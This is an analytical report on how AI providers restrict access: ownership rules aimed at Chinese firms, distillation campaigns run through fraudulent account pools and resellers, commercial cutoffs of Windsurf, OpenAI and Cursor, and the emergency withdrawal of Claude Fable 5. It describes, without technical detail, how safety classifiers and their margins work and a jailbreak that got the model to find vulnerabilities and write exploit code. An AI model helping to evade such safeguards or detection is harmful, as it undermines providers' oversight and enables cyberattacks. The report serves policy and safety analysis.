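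The rule is harder to apply when ownership is indirect, and Anthropic did not explain how it counts such ownership. For example, a company in Shenzhen might own 60 percent of an Irish holding company, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two shares gives the Shenzhen company 36 percent of the Singapore firm, which is less than half. But the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so the firm falls under the ban on firms controlled from China.

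To find such a chain, a provider needs shareholder lists and company records from several countries, and some of those records don't name the ultimate owner. It can reasonably demand them from a large customer that negotiates a contract, but a developer who signs up with a card and an email address reveals far less. For such accounts, Anthropic looks for suspicious signals, such as resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country, and may then require the user to prove their identity or lose access. An identity check can catch a false name, but it is less effective against an employee who uses their own passport, because a passport does not show who owns the employer.

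Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese AI laboratory, set up a shell company with no visible link to itself, which resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and apparently collected customers' exchanges with the models for training. Those customers may not have known they were dealing with MiniMax.

### The distillation accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They mainly wanted to copy its skill at coding, using tools and carrying out multi-step tasks.

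The laboratories mostly bought access from resellers, which ran large pools of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One reseller network had more than 20,000 accounts open at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic traced the traffic to the laboratories by comparing network addresses, payment methods and technical details of the requests, in some cases with help from other companies. It says some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

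MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported more campaigns, this time by seven Chinese laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
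| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

These totals rose steeply, but some of the increase may be traffic that Anthropic would have missed before it improved its detection. Some exchanges were not meant for training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests over ten days.

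The Alibaba figure casts the most doubt on whether the ownership rule works. In 2025, The Decoder named Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect. By the following summer, Alibaba was running the largest distillation campaign Anthropic had measured.

### The replies

None of the three laboratories accused in February had commented publicly or replied to reporters when TechInformed covered the story. The most detailed replies have come from the Chinese government. In July 2026, American officials said Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, its new open-weight model. China's Commerce Ministry denied the claim and described distillation as common practice in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

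Several researchers also doubted the claim about Kimi K3, pointing to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The US government made its case more fully in September, in a joint advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". One weakness of the advisory is that its list of models DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period.

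The agencies also stated that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report of the same month mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. Moonshot also had little time, since Fable 5 was available for a few days in June and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The claim could still be true, because a developer can add data late in training, but there is little public evidence for it.

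China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on it, the state-run Global Times reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry mainly argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and uses it on its own models. Its complaint, which the ministry's argument does not answer, is that the laboratories used false identities to take answers from a company that had refused to serve them.

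Anthropic's evidence about the accounts is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic holds the logs. The company also has a commercial interest in the dispute, and it used the February post to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Its claim that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models is less well supported, because a count of exchanges measures how much a laboratory took but not how much worse its model would have been without them.

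### Keeping the provider within the law

Whether these blocks worked depends on their purpose. If OpenAI or Anthropic mainly wanted to stay within the law, it may not matter much if some blocked users still get access, because a company that refuses every request it can recognise as forbidden is in a much better legal position than one that knowingly sells access to blocked users.

American sanctions already restricted business with Iran, Cuba and North Korea in 2024, but no general American ban stopped OpenAI from serving ordinary Chinese developers, and Microsoft openly continued to serve them. Anthropic cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks" for its regional limits but didn't name a law that required its ownership rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both went further than the known law required, perhaps because they expected it to change. It changed in June 2026, when the US government barred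 foreign nationals from two Claude models.

The blocks probably serve this aim reasonably well, but outsiders have little evidence either way. They would need to know which legal duties the companies were worried about and whether regulators were satisfied.

### Denying capability

The blocks did much less to prevent access to good models. In 2024 a Chinese company could turn to Azure instead. Developers who already called the API through servers abroad noticed no immediate change, according to a summary in *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024), which Caixin published before the block began.

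Two years later, people in blocked countries were still using Claude in large numbers. A Chinese app studio used it to run fake dating-app profiles that sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversarial countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some people used Claude without meaning to. Moonshot passed one Kimi user's requests to Claude, and Anthropic believes that the user was probably connected to the Chinese army and was analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance.

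A block can still deter people who won't pay a reseller or risk losing an account. The individual developers who lost access to Azure in October 2024 probably had fewer alternatives than the companies that kept it. So the blocks may have kept out hobbyists and small firms while well-funded laboratories, whose use worried Anthropic most, kept using the models. Nobody seems to have measured how many blocked users gave up, how many moved to a Chinese model and how many regained access another way.

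Chinese models have become far more popular since the 2024 block. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of open models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and led by more than 400 million downloads by March 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use in scientific papers that used a single family of models.

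The timing and geography of Chinese models' growth don't fit well with the idea that OpenAI created its own competition by blocking access. Alibaba's Qwen2 already topped a leading ranking of open models in June 2024, before the block began. Much of the later growth came from price and quality, which attract customers who were never blocked. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that some American companies moved work to Chinese models to save money. China's government was also promoting open models, and American developers had released few strong ones.

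*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) comes closest to testing whether such blocks hold. It tracked forks, which are copies of a software project that programmers make to modify it, around several American policy events. Forks of Chinese projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, against 0.012 for American ones, a difference of about one fork per project every two months. This suggests that American restrictions push some developers towards Chinese models. But the study pooled its events, so it can't isolate the effect of one company's decision to enforce its own terms, and developers may fork a project out of interest without switching to its model.

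A better study could compare developers in Hong Kong with similar ones in Singapore, which OpenAI supported, before and after July 2024. It would have to separate the Hong Kong developers who moved to Azure from those who lost access to OpenAI's models altogether.

### Preventing distillation

Location and ownership rules are less effective against distillation than against ordinary use, because a laboratory that loses access keeps the answers it has already collected.

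At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 860 per account. At that rate, 151 million exchanges would take about 176,000 days of account use. By this rough estimate, Alibaba would need about 5,900 accounts if Anthropic closed each one after a month, or 176,000 if it closed each one after a day. Faster detection could therefore make distillation much more expensive, even if Anthropic never caught every account. But when Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

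Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. It has also made Claude's answers less useful for training, which works even when Anthropic is wrong about where a user is. For example, it shows a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. In the clearest success in its September report, Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which its employees thought had weaker safeguards.

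The American agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That could work, but it would harm customers whom the provider wrongly suspected, and they may never find out that their answers were deliberately made worse. The people in Ukraine and Spain who got OpenAI's warning in 2024 at least knew that something was wrong.

Chinese organisations were still finding new ways to train on American models' answers in November 2026, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The pressure on them has since grown, with the US government and American AI companies clamping down at the same time, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Moonshot expects the gap between its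 major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Chinese releases slow in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from losing Claude and how much from losing chips.

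## Whether cutoffs of competitors enforce terms or protect market position

Anthropic and OpenAI also worry about distillation by American customers. When a customer is a rival developer, or a company that a rival is about to buy, the provider has both a security reason and a commercial reason to stop selling to it. The cutoffs of Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor are hard to judge because each time the provider gave a plausible reason but also stood to gain commercially.

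### What the ban on competing products covers

According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval. The terms also forbid reverse engineering. OpenAI has comparable terms and says that those of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are similar.

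A company that trains its own model on Claude's answers without permission clearly breaks this rule. A rival's engineer who asks Claude to write software for a new model probably breaks it too, even if the model isn't trained on Claude's answers. The wording could also cover an independent coding tool that runs on Claude, because the tool competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic has nonetheless supplied Claude to such tools, including Windsurf and Cursor, and presumably approved this use.

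The ban also widens as the provider's business grows. A start-up that sells legal research software doesn't compete with a provider that only sells models, but it may once the provider launches a legal product. The contract may then forbid the start-up's main business, even though the start-up has changed nothing.

A rule this broad gives the provider a lot of discretion, so its wording is little evidence of why a provider cut someone off. Comparing how the provider treats customers in similar positions is more useful.

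### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf makes a coding tool that competes with Claude Code. In early June 2025, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut nearly all of the company's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet Thinking. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf published before Cognition acquired the company. Windsurf had some capacity for the same models through other suppliers, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice.

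Anthropic first said it cut Windsurf's access to Claude because it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", according to a spokesperson quoted in *Popular AI apps get caught in the crosshairs of Anthropic and OpenAI*. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and a few days after the spokesperson's statement, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said more directly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing resources, but The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that the expected purchase was the main reason.

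Anthropic may have had to turn a customer away because of the shortage and chosen Windsurf because of the expected purchase. But the shortage doesn't fully explain the decision. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and its users could still reach Claude with API keys from their own Anthropic accounts, which also used Anthropic's computers.

Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude because it expected OpenAI to acquire the company. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent. The sources describe no accusation that Windsurf had broken its contract or passed Claude's answers to OpenAI.

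OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's executives and some of its key staff, and Cognition took over the company in mid-July. On 16 July, Cognition announced that all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model. Anthropic had been adding capacity with Amazon's help, which may have made this easier. Still, Anthropic restored direct access within days of the change that ruled out OpenAI as owner, which fits Kaplan's explanation much better than the first.

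### OpenAI, August 2025

Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, this time alleging a breach. It announced the decision on 1 August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before the launch, in "direct violation" of the terms.

WIRED also reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and systematically compared Claude with its own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* says the tests covered coding, creative writing and responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. She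 called the decision disappointing and noted that OpenAI had not cut off Anthropic in return.

The two companies were partly talking about different things, since Nulty complained about engineers using a coding tool and Wong defended comparing models. Comparing two models' answers to a dangerous prompt is ordinary safety work, but writing the software for GPT-5 with Claude Code's help would be competing use on almost any reading of the terms. A test can also fall in between. If a developer finds that Claude solves a type of coding problem better and then trains its own model until it catches up, it has used Claude to improve a competing model, even if it never trains on Claude's answers.

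Anthropic accepted part of OpenAI's defence, since it said it would keep allowing API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse reports this as a promise to OpenAI, but The Decoder says Anthropic didn't make clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. If OpenAI kept that access, Anthropic had removed roughly what its terms forbid and left the rest. If it did not, Anthropic had also stopped a competitor from checking how its models compared, just before a major launch.

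There is little public evidence for the breach. Nulty made a specific accusation, and Wong did not deny that OpenAI used Claude, but neither statement shows how many engineers used Claude Code or what they built with it. OpenAI could also have used Claude heavily without learning much it could copy. Of the three cases, this is still the closest to ordinary enforcement, because Anthropic objected to something the customer had allegedly done.

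### Cursor, August to December 2026

Cursor is a coding tool that lets developers choose among models from several providers. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI relied on a change-of-control clause to cancel its agreement with Cursor. Such a clause lets a supplier cancel when someone else buys the customer, because the supplier may trust one owner and not another. The supplier doesn't have to prove a breach, but it has to act within a set period. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said the agreement gave it "a limited time window" to cancel, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed, which came to 76 days.

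The shutoff date was exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase. That may be how long OpenAI had to end the contract, although OpenAI didn't say so. If the limit was 90 days, OpenAI had good reason to give notice before knowing whether it could reach a new agreement with SpaceX, because after 12 November it might have lost the right to end the contract.

During the notice period, OpenAI would keep supplying the models Cursor already had but would not provide new ones, starting with its next model, Astra. Developers could also keep using OpenAI's models in the editor through their own API keys, cloud accounts, or an add-on for Codex, OpenAI's competing coding tool. OpenAI warned that personal keys and cloud accounts would work only for some features.

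OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both Twitter, now called X, and xAI had since become part of SpaceX. The xAI violation consisted of training its models on OpenAI's outputs, which is what OpenAI would have feared from SpaceX. Musk's admission is therefore strong evidence about Cursor's new owner, but not about Cursor itself. The market research firm IDC noted in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models.

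Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor users' traffic. He also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Truell had a reason to play down the loss, but the number is plausible for a tool that also offered models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, also thought OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed, because Cursor and SpaceX had already released a model together, Grok 4.5. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Truell, who by then worked for SpaceX, said the companies were talking.

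The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Reuters also reports the reversal in *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). The editor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build the week of the announcement, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The refusal to supply new models apparently did take effect in the meantime, since Astra was added to the editor's own list of models only with the December deal.

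OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for its models and their outputs, and credited "important technical progress" by the two teams, which it did not describe. The outcome gives some support to OpenAI's stated reason, since a company that mainly wanted to weaken a competitor to Codex would have had little cause to come back with its best model. But the threat of a cutoff may also have helped OpenAI get better terms, and OpenAI may not have wanted to leave Cursor's users to Anthropic.

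### The three cases compared

| | Windsurf | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Expected purchase by a rival; limited capacity | Alleged breach by the customer | Completed purchase by a rival; past breaches by the new owner's companies |
| Evidence given | Press reports of the purchase | A spokesman's statement | A broken Twitter contract; Musk's testimony about xAI |
| Notice | Less than a week | Not reported | 76 days, then an extension |
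| Exceptions | Users' own keys; other suppliers | Benchmarking and safety evaluation | Existing models until the deadline; users' own keys, cloud channels and Codex |
| Likely gain to the provider | Capacity for other customers; a weaker rival to Claude Code | Less help for a rival's engineers | A stronger position for Codex; control over outputs |
| Outcome | Direct access to a newer model by mid-July | API access ended, with the exception in doubt | New agreement; no cutoff |

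Anthropic's response to SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is the best evidence that it did not act on principle alone when it cut off Windsurf. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf because OpenAI, a rival model developer, was expected to buy the coding tool in 2025. SpaceX was also a rival model developer, and it had already bought Cursor, yet Anthropic planned to increase its supply. Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to devote more computing power to Claude in Cursor.

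IDC suggests that the computing power Anthropic gets from SpaceX may be worth more to it than protection from competition by Cursor and Grok. Anthropic may also have had more capacity to spare in 2026, or may have seen OpenAI as the more dangerous rival. These are all sensible business reasons, but none is a rule that another customer could read in advance and rely on.

The exceptions also bear on motive. If a provider's main fear is that the new owner will collect its model's answers, letting users bring their own keys is an odd concession, because the editor must still receive each answer to show it. The owner could, in principle, save a copy whoever paid for the request. IDC replies that personal keys put each developer in a direct contract with OpenAI, which should make misuse easier to trace. They would also split one large, orderly stream of answers into many small ones. The exception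 therefore reduces the risk of distillation without removing it, and it also benefits OpenAI by keeping users paying for its models.

A cutoff can enforce the terms and protect market position at the same time. Distillation harms a provider competitively because the provider loses sales to a cheaper copy of its own work. A provider that guards its outputs is therefore protecting its market position, and it may have every right to do so. The harder cases are those in which the provider has no evidence of copying and would gain from the cutoff even if nobody copied anything. Windsurf is the clearest example. Cursor is in between, because OpenAI had proof of earlier distillation by a company that now had the same owner as Cursor.

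### When refusing to supply a rival is illegal

American competition law lets companies choose their customers, with few exceptions. A single company's refusal can violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on monopolies, only if the company has monopoly power or comes dangerously close to getting it. Courts usually look for a lasting market share well above half. Even a monopolist can normally refuse to help a competitor.

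The best-known exception involves a company that ran three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado. For years it had offered a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It ended the pass and then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company. It had given up profitable business that its customers liked, and it had no convincing reason except to hurt the smaller rival. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described the Aspen ruling as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability, and lower courts have applied it narrowly since.

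The three AI cutoffs resemble Aspen in one respect, because in each the provider ended or threatened to end a voluntary arrangement while still selling the same models to others. But a complaint would probably fail to show market power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell strong coding models, and Truell's own figure of 5 percent would make it hard to argue that Cursor could not compete without OpenAI.

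The cases would also differ on lost profit. If Anthropic was short of capacity, it could sell Windsurf's share to someone else and lose nothing, so it would not have made the kind of sacrifice that counted against Aspen Skiing Company. OpenAI is more exposed, because IDC thought OpenAI was willing to give up revenue from Cursor to control how its strongest models reach developers. OpenAI would answer that it was avoiding a loss from distillation, which is a much better business reason than Aspen Skiing Company had.

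The dispute over Facebook's API is closer to the AI cases. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in 2020, in part for cutting off apps that competed with it. In 2021 federal judge James Boasberg held that a general policy of refusing API access to competitors was lawful even for a monopolist. He did not decide whether Facebook had broken the law by withdrawing access from particular apps that already had it, because those cutoffs happened in 2013 or earlier, too long ago for the order the agency wanted. Under this reasoning, a dominant AI provider would run less legal risk by never supplying a rival than by supplying one for years and then stopping.

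European law gives customers somewhat more protection. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, and courts generally presume dominance when a company has held more than half of a market for some time. In 1974 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Commercial Solvents, which had stopped selling a raw material to an Italian maker of a tuberculosis drug after deciding to produce the drug itself. That ruling could be cited against a dominant AI provider that started selling its own coding tool and then cut off independent ones.

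In *Bronner* (1998), the Court set a stricter test for companies that want access to something a dominant rival built for itself. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, it must lack an objective justification, and the thing refused must be indispensable, with no real or potential substitute. Windsurf and Cursor could hardly pass this test, because both had other models to offer.

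But the Court relaxed the test in February 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto. The Court held that when a dominant company has designed a platform for others to use, refusing access can be an abuse even if the platform is not indispensable. The company can still refuse if connecting the app would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. A model API is also meant for others to use, so this ruling may help customers of a dominant AI provider. The comparison is inexact because the charging company wanted its app to work on Google's platform, while Cursor was buying OpenAI's answers to resell to its own users.

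Suppose one provider supplies 80 percent of all model use in coding tools and also sells its own tool. A rival developer buys an independent tool, and the provider cuts off that tool's API access the next day. In an American court, the tool's new owner would have an arguable but difficult claim. It would have a better claim in Europe, where the provider would have to show that the risk of distillation was real and that it had no milder way to control that risk. OpenAI's December agreement would weaken the provider's defense, because it suggests that contract terms and technical controls can sometimes be enough.

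EU regulators have looked into a related cutoff in which AI companies lost access. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into new WhatsApp terms that barred providers of general-purpose AI chatbots from using its business API to offer them. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has its own chatbot on the app. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy that same month, while its own inquiry continued. WhatsApp has a much stronger position among messaging apps than any one provider has among AI models, so regulators can more easily bring a competition case against it.

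Another set of European rules, meant to make it easier to change cloud providers, is of limited help. As Constantin points out, the rules protect customers that want to leave their provider, but not those whose provider ends their service.

The law is much stricter if competing providers agree to cut off the same customer. Such an agreement can be illegal even when none of them is dominant, because it takes away the other suppliers a customer could normally turn to when one cuts it off. Providers that share warnings about a dangerous user would therefore be wise to decide separately whether to cut that user off.

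### What this implies for an emergency

The Windsurf case shows that a provider can cut off an important business customer within days, before the customer has done anything wrong and without a court, a regulator or a finding of breach. The same ability would be valuable if a provider learned that a customer was using its model to prepare an attack.

These cases provide much less evidence about whether a provider would revoke access to stop an immediate danger. The models that Anthropic withheld from Windsurf stayed available to other customers, so Anthropic cannot have thought they were too dangerous to serve. OpenAI did raise safety in its notice to Cursor. It wrote that advancing capabilities gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, and linked to an article about critical cyber capabilities. But OpenAI was prepared to leave its existing models in Cursor for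 76 days, and it offered developers several ways to keep using them afterwards. It was worried about who would control access to a powerful new model, and did not treat the models already in use as an immediate danger.

A provider may benefit from cutting off a rival even if doing so prevents no harm, but it loses business when it withdraws a model from everyone. A company's willingness to cut off a rival is therefore poor evidence that it would withdraw a dangerous model.

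Commercial cutoffs give customers grounds for suspicion, so if a provider cuts off a competitor for a real safety reason, people may not believe it, particularly if it can't publish the evidence. Commercial cutoffs also give every integrator a reason to keep a second supplier, as Cursor did, which would make an emergency withdrawal less disruptive.

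## How fast and how completely a whole model can be withdrawn

An emergency shutdown has to stop a model for every user, not just for a rival the provider has cut off. The closest test so far is the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic stopped the models in one evening and took almost three weeks to restore them.

### The launch and the bypass

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safeguards had to prevent people from using the model's hacking skills.

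Many of those safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block it if the user seems to want help with a harmful cybersecurity task. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore succeed without reaching anything dangerous, if it only unblocks a request in the margin. A more serious jailbreak unblocks a particular harmful behaviour, and a "universal" one unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said in its statement on the shutdown that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also said that probably no provider could prevent every narrow jailbreak.

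Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that he mentioned it on a call scheduled for another subject. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, were told that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback.

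### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Senior officials met on Friday morning and then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A company source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand slightly differently, as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued over three calls that the jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic left the models up, and at 5:21 pm it received an export-control order from the Commerce Department.

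The order required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, under threat of civil and criminal penalties. It did not require a general shutdown. The government applied a "deemed export" standard, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Paris, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

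Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because that was the only response it could be sure complied with the order. It could in principle have kept serving Americans in the United States, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider can see a network address and perhaps a payment card, neither of which shows citizenship. It sees even less about an integrator's users, who may never have had an account with the provider.

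The shutdown was broad partly because it had to happen quickly. If the government had allowed a few weeks for compliance, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving American organisations whose staff it could vet, which is roughly how access began to return two weeks later.

### Four hours and 38 minutes

Several public records make it possible to time the shutdown. Anthropic's statement gives the time the order arrived. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserve the companies' status notices. Willison's test script sent a request about once a minute, so its log shows almost exactly when his own access ended. A notice from the reseller APIYI, *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026), shows what happened on Amazon's cloud.

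| Eastern time, 12 June | Time since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | 0 | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 pm | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic's status page says it has suspended access |
| 9:01 pm | 3 h 40 min | Willison can still use Fable 5 in the chat app and Claude Code |
| 9:26 pm | 4 h 5 min | AWS says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:57 pm | 4 h 36 min | Willison's last successful API request |
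| 9:59 pm | 4 h 38 min | Willison's first failed request |
| 10:25 pm | 5 h 4 min | APIYI reports that requests through AWS are failing |

The figure of 4 hours and 38 minutes is for one account. It is probably fairly typical, since Herrera and Nolan, like Axios, say that users had lost access by about 10 pm. But Anthropic may have cut off some accounts earlier, and nobody has published when the last one stopped working.

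Anthropic probably spent most of that time deciding what to do. For the first 209 minutes there was no public sign of a shutdown. Anthropic had to read the letter, work out what would comply, and prepare an explanation for its customers. The remaining 69 minutes, between the status notice and Willison's first failure, are a better estimate of how long the technical work took. The estimate is still rough, because Anthropic may have posted the notice before starting that work, or removed the model from its products one at a time.

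Measuring from 5:21 pm also makes the withdrawal look faster than it was. The model was stopped almost nine hours after the government's first demand at 1 pm, and more than a day after Jassy's warning. Part of the delay came from finding the person who could decide. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes, and that the company had offered other senior leaders in the meantime. Unlike the security team in O'Brien and colleagues' antiviral scenario, nobody at Anthropic was willing to stop the model without waiting for him, because the company disagreed that there was an emergency.

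A provider that was itself convinced of a danger could skip the argument and might finish the withdrawal in an hour or two. But Anthropic had known since early afternoon that officials wanted the models withdrawn and could have prepared, so a company that got such a letter with no warning might need longer.

Whether a few hours is fast enough depends on the danger. It would probably be fast enough for a jailbreak that attackers still had to turn into working attacks, but far too slow for an AI agent that was already breaking into other computers, because the agent could do most of its damage before the model was withdrawn.

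Four minutes after Willison's access ended, Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the model it was directing Fable 5's users to. Many users moving to Opus 4.8 at once may have caused the errors. But the status log copied by IsDown (2026) includes no cause, and Opus 4.8 had had similar trouble earlier that week, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### Stopping the cloud channels

Anthropic could not remove the models from Amazon's servers itself, so it had to ask AWS. AWS announced at 9:26 pm that it was revoking access for all users in all regions. By 10:25 pm, APIYI's requests through Amazon Bedrock were failing.

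The error message from Anthropic's own API included the missing model's name, but Bedrock gave APIYI a general server error and the advice to "try your request again", which suggests a temporary failure. Engineers who saw it might have spent hours looking for a fault in their own systems.

Integrators stopped offering Fable 5 because they had lost access to it. GitHub (2026) announced on 12 June that it had suspended the model in every version of Copilot, its coding assistant. Netlify, a web host that passes its customers' requests on to AI models, posted a notice at 4:25 am the next day, about 11 hours after the order, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). Its customers' requests to Fable 5 had presumably been failing for much of the night.

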